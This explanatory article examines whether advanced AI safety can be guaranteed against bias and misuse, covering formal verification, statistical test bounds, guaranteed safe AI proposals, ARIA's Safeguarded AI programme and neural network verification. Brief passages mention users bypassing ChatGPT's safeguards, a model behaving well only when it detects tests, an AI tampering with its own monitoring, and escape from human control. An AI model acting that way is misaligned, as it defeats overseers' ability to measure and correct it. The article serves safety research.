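# Whether the safety of advanced AI can be guaranteed against bias and deliberate misuse

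## What a safety guarantee is and why testing does not give one

A safety guarantee for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a claim about the system's behaviour, proven from stated assumptions. The claim may cover every possible case or set an upper limit on the probability of failure. Engineers have long used such proofs for aircraft controllers, medical devices and some system software. Companies that build large AI models instead test them, often by asking people to attack them, and repair the failures they find. Some researchers think this is not enough for systems that may soon be as critical as aircraft or power plants, and they want proofs for these systems too.

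How much proofs could guarantee depends on the kind of harm. Bias means systematic and unjustified differences in how a system treats people of different groups. For example, a screening program might turn down qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally qualified applicants from another. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal gets a chatbot to help him break into a hospital's computers.

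### Specifications, proofs and assumptions

A bank whose chatbot can read customer records might want it never to reveal one customer's account number to another. Before anyone can prove that it never will, someone has to write a specification, which is a precise statement of the requirement. One example is that no output contains a string of digits matching the account number of anyone except the logged-in customer. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. The checking procedure is called a verifier, and the checkable object it produces, such as the proof itself, is called a certificate.

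A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that breaks the specification under the stated assumptions. A sound verifier may still fail to certify a chatbot that meets the specification, which delays the bank and costs it money but does not cause a leak.

A proof covers every case within a given mathematical model of the system, while testing checks only particular cases. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security of AI systems, describes the benefit as removing entire classes of vulnerability, where ordinary practice patches one instance at a time. Its examples include proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems. The agenda also acknowledges that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks.

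In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, distinguishes four levels: the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. There is a gap between each level and the next, and a proof closes only the one between specification and implementation. The bank's chatbot could still spell out an account number in words, which would satisfy the specification but defeat its purpose. The bank could also run a faulty copy of the program on its servers, and the proof would not cover that copy.

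Assumptions are the premises that a proof uses without proving them. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety and fairness of autonomous systems, adds that guarantees are only as good as the model in which they hold. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They obtained a guarantee that bugs in the program itself would not make it fail, but the guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the physics of landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even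 a perfect proof of the software would have left the other 80% in place.

### Four strengths of assurance

The bank might offer its customers any of four statements, and the differences between them matter for everything that follows.

| Strength | What the bank could state | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for all inputs | "Whatever anyone types, the chatbot never outputs another customer's account number." | The specification captures the wish, the model of the system is accurate, and the verifier is sound. |
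| Proven bound on the probability of failure | "The probability of such an output is at most one in a million per conversation." | The same, and the probabilities that enter the proof are correct. |
| Statistical bound from sampled tests | "We drew 10,000 conversations at random and saw no leak, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 leak." | Conversations in use resemble the sample, and the testers recognise a leak when they see one. |
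| Test report with no bound | "Our testers attacked the chatbot for two weeks, found five leaks, and we repaired them." | The testers reported honestly. |

Researchers have proved that certain properties of some small neural networks hold for every input. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, cites ACAS Xu, a family of networks meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Verification tools can check properties that relate those networks' inputs to their outputs. The report warns that such proofs become very hard to obtain as systems grow. It describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems, but notes that they can miss rare events.

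Proven and statistical bounds are easy to confuse because both are expressed as numbers. A proven bound is deduced from what is known about the parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which gave its name to a family of proposals for proving AI systems safe, illustrates this with redundant components. If each of two components fails at most once in *n* cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. Two leak detectors that each miss one leak in a thousand would then together miss one in a million. But the assumption of independence is fragile. If neither detector recognises a number written out in words, both will miss the same leaks and the calculation will no longer hold.

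When no proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker standard, an estimate of an upper bound on harm that converges on the correct value as computing power increases. At any given moment, the estimate may still be too low.

### What ten thousand clean tests establish

If a system fails on a fraction *p* of the queries it receives, the probability that it passes all of *n* randomly drawn, independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passes. This rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

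With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is therefore about 3 in 10,000. If the true failure rate were that high or higher, a clean run would occur at most about one time in twenty. This may be reassuring for a small pilot. But a public chatbot may answer a million queries a day, and a rate just under the bound would then mean almost 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million clean tests. A retrained model is a different system, so the count starts again after each retraining.

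Even experts can read too much into a test without failures. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and they conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would complete such a run 37% of the time. With 95% confidence, the run shows only that the failure rate is below about three per million miles.

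All of these figures also depend on the tests being a fair sample of use. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was checked on and the cases it meets later, and deployment can itself cause one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who grow used to self-driving cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. The million clean miles were then driven in traffic unlike what the cars now meet. They add the more troubling possibility that an advanced model might pick up on features that occur only in tests and behave well only when those features are present. More tests of the same kind would not expose this behavior.

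### When someone chooses the input

An adversary is someone who chooses inputs, or changes the system, to make it fail. Sampled tests measure the system's average behavior, so they can miss the failures an adversary would look for.

Let *D*(*x*) be the share of ordinary queries that consist of the input *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the system fails on *x*. Random tests estimate the average failure rate, which is the sum of *D*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) over all inputs. An adversary cares about the largest value of *f*(*x*) among the inputs they can send. If the average is at most *p*, then each *f*(*x*) is at most *p* divided by *D*(*x*). For an input that makes up one in a million ordinary queries, and with *p* at 3 in 10,000, that upper limit is 300, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. The system could fail every time on that input, and on many other rare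 inputs, and still pass the test.

At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, a person with no special skill who sends 10,000 ordinary queries at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Someone who studies the failures, varies the wording and shares what works will usually need far fewer attempts.

Developers know this, so they employ red teams, people who attack a model before its release. A red team can prove that a weakness exists by finding it. If it finds nothing, the developer learns only that these people found nothing in the time they had. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT in detail, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its public release. This example is old and concerns a single product, but the problem is general, because nothing guarantees that a red team is as skilled as the people who attack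 the model later.

A proof for all inputs does not have this weakness, because it covers whichever input an adversary chooses. But it protects only against the kind of adversary it assumes. For example, a proof about what people can type into the bank's chatbot gives no protection from an employee who alters the program.

### Bias and misuse as targets

Bias shows up as a pattern over many people. An auditor can learn almost nothing about it from a single rejection, since a fair system also rejects people. Suppose a screening program turns down 34% of 5,000 applicants from one group and 30% of 5,000 from another. The gap is four percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 applicants from each group, the margin would be about 13 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Even a very large sample would not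 be enough to show whether the gap is unjustified.

Sampled tests therefore work fairly well for bias, but poorly for small groups. If a group sends 1% of all queries, about 100 of the 10,000 clean tests will have come from its members, and 100 clean tests put a bound of only 3% on the group's failure rate. At a million queries a day, the group sends 10,000, so up to 300 could fail. The overall bound also allows 300 failures a day, so all of them could fall on this one group without changing that bound.

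Someone trying to misuse an AI system may need to succeed only once. If a chatbot refuses 99.99% of requests for help with a weapon, a person whose request it answers still gets that help and can pass it on. The average refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of this danger, and a statistical bound on the rate has the same defect. The rate is informative, however, when the harm depends on volume. A single piece of disinformation does little damage, and the harm that Dalrymple and colleagues describe comes from making false material cheap to produce in large quantities.

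The two targets can also overlap. *Science of Safe AI* lists a model's fairness among the things an attacker may want to compromise. For example, an attacker could tamper with a hiring system's training data to make the system mark down one group. An audit that found no bias before the tampering would offer no protection.

### The comparison with bridges

The wish for guarantees owes much to older branches of engineering. The *Singapore Consensus* compares quantitative risk bounds for AI to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, though it acknowledges that present methods cannot give strong assurances about the most capable models. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also see a political benefit,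 because once developers must supply numbers, a society can decide how many accidents of a given size it will accept per year and hold developers to that limit.

The older of the two bridge figures is doubtful. It appears to come from a footnote by the historian David McCullough, reproduced in the blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870's* (2020). McCullough wrote that some forty bridges a year fell in that decade, "or about one out of every four built". He seems to have compared the number of collapses with the number of new bridges, rather than following one set of bridges for ten years. The bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, whose collapse in December 1876 prompted the footnote, was eleven years old, so it would count among the decade's collapses but not among its new bridges.

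It is also unclear whether missing theory was to blame. *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887) also counts at least forty collapses a year and attributes nearly all of them to defects that efficient inspection would easily have detected. For recent decades, *Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data* (Wirkijowski and Moon, 2020) cites an earlier analysis by Cook and colleagues, which found that changes in design and maintenance rules had no significant effect on failure rates in the United States. That analysis used a modern database, so theory may still have accounted for much of the improvement between the 1870s and the twentieth century, but the two percentages alone cannot establish that it did.

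Dickson's more basic objection is that when structural engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, they produce an estimate, usually with the help of past failures, and nobody in the profession mistakes it for a proof. Wirkijowski and Moon's data support him. They matched 125 bridges that had failed through flooding or erosion with their inspection records, and 31 of them had ratings in the category of lowest vulnerability to water. Dickson is less fair when he says the whole movement hopes for failure rates of 0%, since Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow bounds on probability. But such a bound still depends on a model of the world, and Hatfield-Dodds complains that this only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model is accurate enough.

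Engineers can reply that a new bridge is trustworthy before anyone has driven over it because they know the limits within which their equations work. AI developers have no equivalent yet. One reason, according to the Centre for Future Generations report *We have no science of safe AI*, is that the same model may operate in many high-stakes settings at once, and traditional safety standards do not fit a product like that. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is an essay by a physicist who spent six years at a firm whose projects included missile guidance. He grants that the engineering view has some truth, but thinks that people now trying to write engineering specifications for artificial general intelligence are wasting their time.

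Bridge safety is at least the right kind of comparison for bias, because an error rate over many people resembles a failure rate over many bridges, but it leaves out the main difficulty with misuse. An engineer can estimate the worst flood of a century from river records because floods aren't aimed at the bridge. The worst request a chatbot will receive depends on what people are trying to do, and they can change their approach once they learn what the safeguards stop.

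## How a guaranteed safe AI system would work

A proof that a bank's chatbot never outputs another customer's account number covers only the text the chatbot produces. Many harms come later, when someone acts on the text, or when the system itself moves money or steers a car. Proving anything about those harms requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the people and things around it. Dalrymple and colleagues combine a world model with a specification and a verifier, and call a system guaranteed safe if the three together yield a quantitative guarantee.

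### From a proposed action to its release

Suppose the bank lets its chatbot make payments. Under the bank's specification, a payment must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the customer unable to cover next month's bills. A customer asks the chatbot to pay off her credit card, and it proposes a transfer of £2,000.

The proposal goes to the verifier before it reaches the payment system. The verifier uses the world model, which here describes the customer's balance, wages and bills and how each might vary, to calculate the possible effects of the transfer. If it can show that the probability of a shortfall is below the limit, it issues a certificate and the payment goes out. Otherwise the payment stays blocked, even if it would have been harmless.

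Nothing the chatbot proposes takes effect without the verifier's approval, so the guarantee does not depend on how the developer trained the chatbot or on whether anyone understands its inner workings. Older proposals for keeping a powerful AI "in a box" mostly restricted the channels through which it could act. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead allow only verified outputs to take effect.

The verifier can also certify the system's whole policy before deployment. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action from what it has observed so far, and the certification must cover every situation in the world model. This is usually much harder than checking one transfer.

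Blocking a payment only delays it, but switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system into a safe state, and monitors that detect signs that the world model no longer matches reality.

### The definition

Under Definition 3.1 of their paper, a guaranteed safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a specification and a verifier, and it meets three conditions:

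- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible it errs on the side of caution, by allowing for more outcomes than can really occur.

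The condition on the world model is very demanding. For the bank, the model must account for a thief who has stolen the customer's password.

An appendix restates the definition of a guaranteed safe system as a tuple ⟨π, *m*, ψ, *V*⟩. π is the policy, and *m* is the world model, which maps the present state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a bill goes unpaid. The verifier *V* computes or estimates that number, possibly as a range. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set, such as the numbers below 0.0001.

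The world model returns a set of distributions because some probabilities are unknown, such as how likely a particular customer is to lie to the chatbot. The modeller can list honest and dishonest behaviour as possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must then check the specification for each. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating all human behaviour this way, since they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. The approach suits misuse because an adversary's choices don't follow a fixed distribution. But the verifier will then block every action that would be dangerous under the worst behaviour listed, even when an honest customer asks for it.

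### What a specification of harm looks like

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme that he directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a sample specification. Slightly simplified, it reads:

P( some person is harmed if the AI acts, and that person is not harmed if the AI does nothing ) < 10⁻⁴

The probability covers everything the world model leaves uncertain, such as the weather or whether a pump fails. The formula compares outcomes with and without the AI, and each uncertainty turns out the same way in both cases, so the formula counts only harm that would not have occurred without the AI.

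Misuse fits this formula fairly well. If a poisoner succeeds only because a chatbot helped him, his victim is harmed in the first case and unharmed in the second, so the event counts. It doesn't count if he would have succeeded anyway. The difficulty is that the world model has to represent poisoners and what they can already do without help.

The formula handles bias poorly. Suppose a screening program unfairly rejects a qualified applicant. The formula counts no harm, because she would be no better off if the program did nothing and shortlisted nobody. It also treats an outcome with one victim the same as an outcome with a thousand, and ignores which groups the victims belong to. Dalrymple offers it only as an illustration, and someone concerned about bias could write a different formula, with a fair decision as the baseline or a separate limit for each group.

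The difficulty of writing the specification and world model varies widely across the eight applications that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch. For an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, the specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain classes of security flaw. The world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Programmers already know how to write these down. But for a medical diagnosis agent, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, which only restates the goal.

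### Grades of world model, specification and verifier

Because perfect components are rarely available, Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
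| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Test templates filled in at random |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formulas with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
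| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any moment |
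| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be 0 |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only verifiers at levels 8, 9 and 10 give the strong guarantees that the framework requires; an automated red team, at level 4, does not. For the other two components, Dalrymple and colleagues sort the levels into those that qualify, may qualify depending on details, or fail. A system at level 0 for either component lacks something the definition requires. The methods they discuss for building world models would reach levels 2 to 5, and one system can mix them, with strict models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it.

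World-model level 5 also has no world model, because it covers requirements that hold whatever the world is like, such as those that concern only the system's inputs and outputs. Some rules against bias are of this kind. A verifier could check that a loan decision never changes when only the applicant's recorded ethnicity changes, without predicting anything about the applicant's life. A rule against harmful advice is much harder to check, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues say a robust version would need a very detailed world model.

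An imprecise specification also becomes riskier as the system improves. People often replace a vague word such as "harm" with a measure that usually correlates with it. A system that searches extensively for ways to satisfy the measure may find some that still cause harm, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Verifiers at the top levels are expensive because specialists must do a great deal of work to prove even simple properties of ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to hand most of this work to AI systems that interact only with a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs, and so learn little about the outside world. They also expect the cost per system to fall because developers could reuse specifications and methods for each new model.

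### If the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a guarantee holds when its world model may be wrong. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, given that it was right at all earlier steps. It is then right at all of the first *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the verifier has proved that a policy satisfies the specification over *n* steps of the model, the policy will satisfy it in reality with at least that probability.

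If a model is right 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001), the guaranteed probability of safety over a thousand steps (*n* = 1,000) is only about 37%. To reach 99% over the same period, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000. The true probability of safety may be much higher than this bound, since many wrong predictions do no damage.

The requirement about earlier steps matters because, without it, a limit of 1 in 1,000 on each step's error probability would still allow exactly one error in every run of a thousand steps, making the guarantee worthless. An adversary could come close to causing this by steering the system into situations that the model gets wrong.

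One remedy is to certify the system for a short period and then check it again. With ε = 0.001, the bound over ten steps is 99%. Over a hundred such periods, however, it falls back to 37%, unless the checks between periods detect and correct errors in the model.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This last argument works best for the scenario they have in mind, in which a very capable AI escapes human control. It gives no reason to think that an accurate model exists in cases of bias or crude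 misuse, because a screening program can be biased without planning anything and a person can cause harm with a crude plan that happens to work.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. With this approach, each program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain requirements. The computer that receives the program checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

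This works because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for one widely used proof language, which takes time proportional to the length of the proof. People would therefore not have to trust the AI that wrote the program and its proof, since no AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of something false.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has three steps. AI systems first discover useful knowledge and algorithms. Other AI systems then turn these into proof-carrying code. Finally, the industry adopts a worldwide standard for hardware and operating systems that run only such code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people eventually deploy will mostly not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. The plan depends heavily on the second step, which requires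 extracting what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code without losing what made it useful.

They claim that this combination "can also eliminate misuse". If a company offers an AI over the internet, no customer can talk it into doing what it provably cannot do. If a developer publishes a model with open weights, anyone can run and alter it, but the hardware will not run a version that breaks the rules. In their example, which critics dispute, a terrorist who tries to make a virus meets such a check at every stage, including at the machine that synthesises the DNA.

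The part about online customers is true almost by definition, but it covers only acts the specification forbids, and developers may be unable to forbid some harmful acts without also blocking legitimate work. The part about open weights requires every sufficiently powerful chip to perform the check. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this and call for a legal mandate on hardware providers. Chips without the check will run whatever their owner loads, so a person with enough of them could avoid the whole scheme. The word "eliminate" describes what a complete system with a perfect specification would achieve, not how likely such a system is.

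Preventing bias depends much less on controlling the hardware than preventing deliberate misuse does. A company that screens job applicants is easy to find and already regulated, and it usually doesn't try to evade oversight. The same machinery could enforce a rule about fair treatment, but the company would first need one that captures what fairness requires.

### A cautious bound over many theories

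The proposals so far assume a trustworthy world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses what to do when many candidate models, called theories, fit the data and nobody knows which is true.

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but no one knows who. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, those who see no danger may pull the average below the correct estimate. If it uses the highest estimate, the result can never be lower than the correct one, but a single member with an implausible theory could block every action. To prevent this, the researchers weight each theory by how plausible it is given the data.

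Let *p*ᵢ be the weight of theory *i* before any data, and *q*ᵢ its weight after the data, calculated by Bayes' rule. Let *h*ᵢ(*x*) be the probability that action *x* causes harm if theory *i* is true, and let the subscript *t* mark the true theory. For any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions:

*h*ₜ(*x*) ≤ maxᵢ [ *q*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ(*x*) ] / ( δ × *p*ₜ )

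The bound holds because the true theory generated the data, so the data are unlikely to lower its weight *q*ₜ by much. With probability at least 1 − δ, *q*ₜ never falls below δ × *p*ₜ. The product *q*ₜ × *h*ₜ(*x*) cannot exceed the largest such product among all theories, and dividing that largest product by δ × *p*ₜ gives the bound.

A sharper version drops theories that have become too implausible. Rank the theories by current weight, and keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ × *p*ₜ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always remains in the kept set, which gives:

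*h*ₜ(*x*) ≤ the largest *h*ᵢ(*x*) among the kept theories

Take four theories about the bank's customer, each with an initial weight of 0.25.

| Theory | Weight after the data | Probability that the payment causes a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.080 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.005 | 0.90 |

The weighted average risk is about 1.2%. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the sharper rule keeps A, B and C but drops D, which gives a bound of 30%, compared with 36% from the first formula. A bank that tolerates a risk of 5% would make the payment based on the average but block it based on either bound.

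With a million theories of equal initial weight instead of only four, α would have to be below 1 in 20 million, and the sharper rule would keep D as well. The first formula would give an upper limit of 90,000 on the probability, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Both versions also need the true theory to be among the candidates from the start with some positive weight, because no amount of data can add a theory the developers left out.

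Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, whose payoffs depended on ten hidden binary digits. Each episode lasted at most 25 turns. To imitate a conflict between profit and safety, the machine exploded if a payoff exceeded a certain threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

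Ten binary digits give 1,024 possible theories, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. At values that low, the agent gets very little done. The experiment therefore supports the theorem without showing that the bound is useful in practice, and Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems. They also warn that any realistic system would need a neural network to estimate these quantities. Its errors could make the bound too low, and an agent might learn to exploit them, or an adversary could look for them.

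A developer who uses this method needs data about when harm occurs, but does not have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when someone records it make the same predictions as long as the records are right. Once the records are wrong, the theory about the records fits the data better. Their concern is an AI that tampers with its own monitoring, but bias creates the same problem without tampering. An employer rarely learns that a rejected applicant would have done the job well, so the data seldom include the harm of unfair rejections.

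### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA, which funds high-risk research for the UK government, committed £59 million to an attempt to build such systems. Dalrymple's original 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper". The most capable AI models of the time would help experts write world models and specifications, and people would audit every change. Other models would search for proofs, and a small, formally verified program would check them. Training would then make the AI's behaviour easier to verify. He wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use could be worth billions of pounds.

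Dalrymple's larger hope was for a political agreement among rival AI developers. A certificate lets rivals check each other's systems even when they have little trust in each other, which Dalrymple and colleagues compare to verifying nuclear treaties. In a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple found conditions under which rival developers might all agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. This approach would have to make the world secure against rogue AI in less than 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

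The plan began to change in 2025, when ARIA stopped selecting a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part, shortly before applications closed. It had set aside £18 million for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the needed skills anyway, and that ARIA would probably have found no bid worth funding.

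ARIA later dropped a planned round of applications in physical systems such as power grids and supply chains. The round was meant to demonstrate a way to deploy AI with far less risk than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the plan was based on the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI, which can be used as readily for harmful purposes as for harmless ones, might not become openly available. ARIA considers that hypothesis false. This seriously weakens the gatekeeper as a defence against misuse, because a gatekeeper stops only people who have no other access to a capable model.

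Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as technical adviser. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to tools for modelling and verification. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will instead work to make society more resilient. The tools are meant to help large numbers of AI agents produce software, hardware designs and control systems with machine-checked proofs, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

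Much of the underlying theory is still being developed. The teams listed on ARIA's *Funded projects* page are to define common languages for world models, specifications and certificates in a document about as long as a dissertation. ARIA also invites bids from teams to build security-critical software with proofs of its main security properties. These teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each finished system.

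The new plan protects the targets of an attack. A firewall with a sound proof can keep out an intruder using any AI, including one that no gatekeeper controls, if the proof covers the intruder's method. It would not stop a chatbot from writing disinformation, and it does not address biased decisions. Ammann's work on how people choose specifications is the part of the programme most clearly relevant to bias. The aim is to find ways for groups with different interests to deliberate over acceptable risks, and methods of combining their preferences when nobody knows them completely.

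## Proving properties of a neural network

Certifying a whole policy before deployment requires proving properties of the neural network that carries it out. Such proofs are possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function made of multiplications, additions and a few kinds of simple nonlinear operation. In practice, they are hard to find because the network has so many operations and possible inputs.

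### Carrying a range of inputs through the layers

Suppose the bank uses a tiny network to spot unusual payments. Its only input, *x*, is the difference between a payment and the customer's usual amount, in thousands of pounds. The network has two neurons, and each applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

- *A* = ReLU(*x*), which is positive when the payment is larger than usual
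- *B* = ReLU(−*x*), which is positive when the payment is smaller than usual
- score = *A* + *B*

The bank freezes the account if the score reaches 1.5. It wants a proof that no payment within £1,000 of the usual amount causes a freeze, so the proof must cover every *x* from −1 to 1.

Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, using only the limits from the previous layer. Here *x* and −*x* both lie between −1 and 1. After the ReLU step, *A* and *B* each lie between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 0 and 2. A few additions are enough to bound the score for infinitely many payments. If the bank froze accounts only at a score of 2.5, this would prove that none of these payments could cause a freeze. With a threshold of 1.5, the method is inconclusive.

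In fact the score never exceeds 1. The bound is too loose because the method treats *A* and *B* as independent, although both depend on *x*. *A* reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and *B* only when *x* is −1. The looseness compounds in deeper networks. If each layer makes the calculated range twice as wide as it should be, ten layers make it about a thousand times too wide.

Branch-and-bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases. When *x* is between −1 and 0, *A* is 0 and *B* is at most 1, so the score is at most 1. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *B* is 0 and *A* is at most 1, so the score is again at most 1. The score stays below 1.5 in both halves, which proves the property. If one half had remained unsettled, the verifier would have split it again. The verifier also looks for a counterexample, an actual input that breaks the property, because finding one ends the search.

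The number of cases grows very quickly with the number of inputs split. Dividing each input's range into ten pieces gives ten cases for one input, 100,000 for five inputs, and a number with more than 3,000 digits for the 3,072 colour values in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. For images, verifiers therefore tend to split on neurons, with one case where a neuron's input is positive and another where it is not. Fixing every neuron in this way makes the network a linear function, which is easy to analyse, but *n* neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

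Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Linear bound propagation describes each neuron's limits with straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above (1 + *x*)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, *x* cancels, which proves that the score is at most 1 without splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools now seem to converge on this method, combined with branch-and-bound and run on graphics processors.

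### Why no exact method is fast on every network

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed that a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "*a* or *b* or not *c*".

With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can evaluate that clause:

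1 − ReLU( 1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*) )

The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails, so the sum of the results for all the clauses is the number that hold. If further neurons rule out inputs other than 0 and 1, a verifier that could always decide whether this sum can reach the total number of clauses could solve any 3-SAT problem. No known method solves every 3-SAT problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

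If they are right, no verifier can be both exact and fast on every ReLU network. This is a weaker obstacle than undecidability, where no procedure can settle every case, however long it runs. A verifier may still be fast on the networks people build, it may leave some cases unresolved, or developers may train networks that are easier to verify.

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks illustrate the first of these. Each has 300 ReLU neurons that can be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds each. The organisers also included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Three tools solved every one, although problems of that size are small for software designed for 3-SAT.

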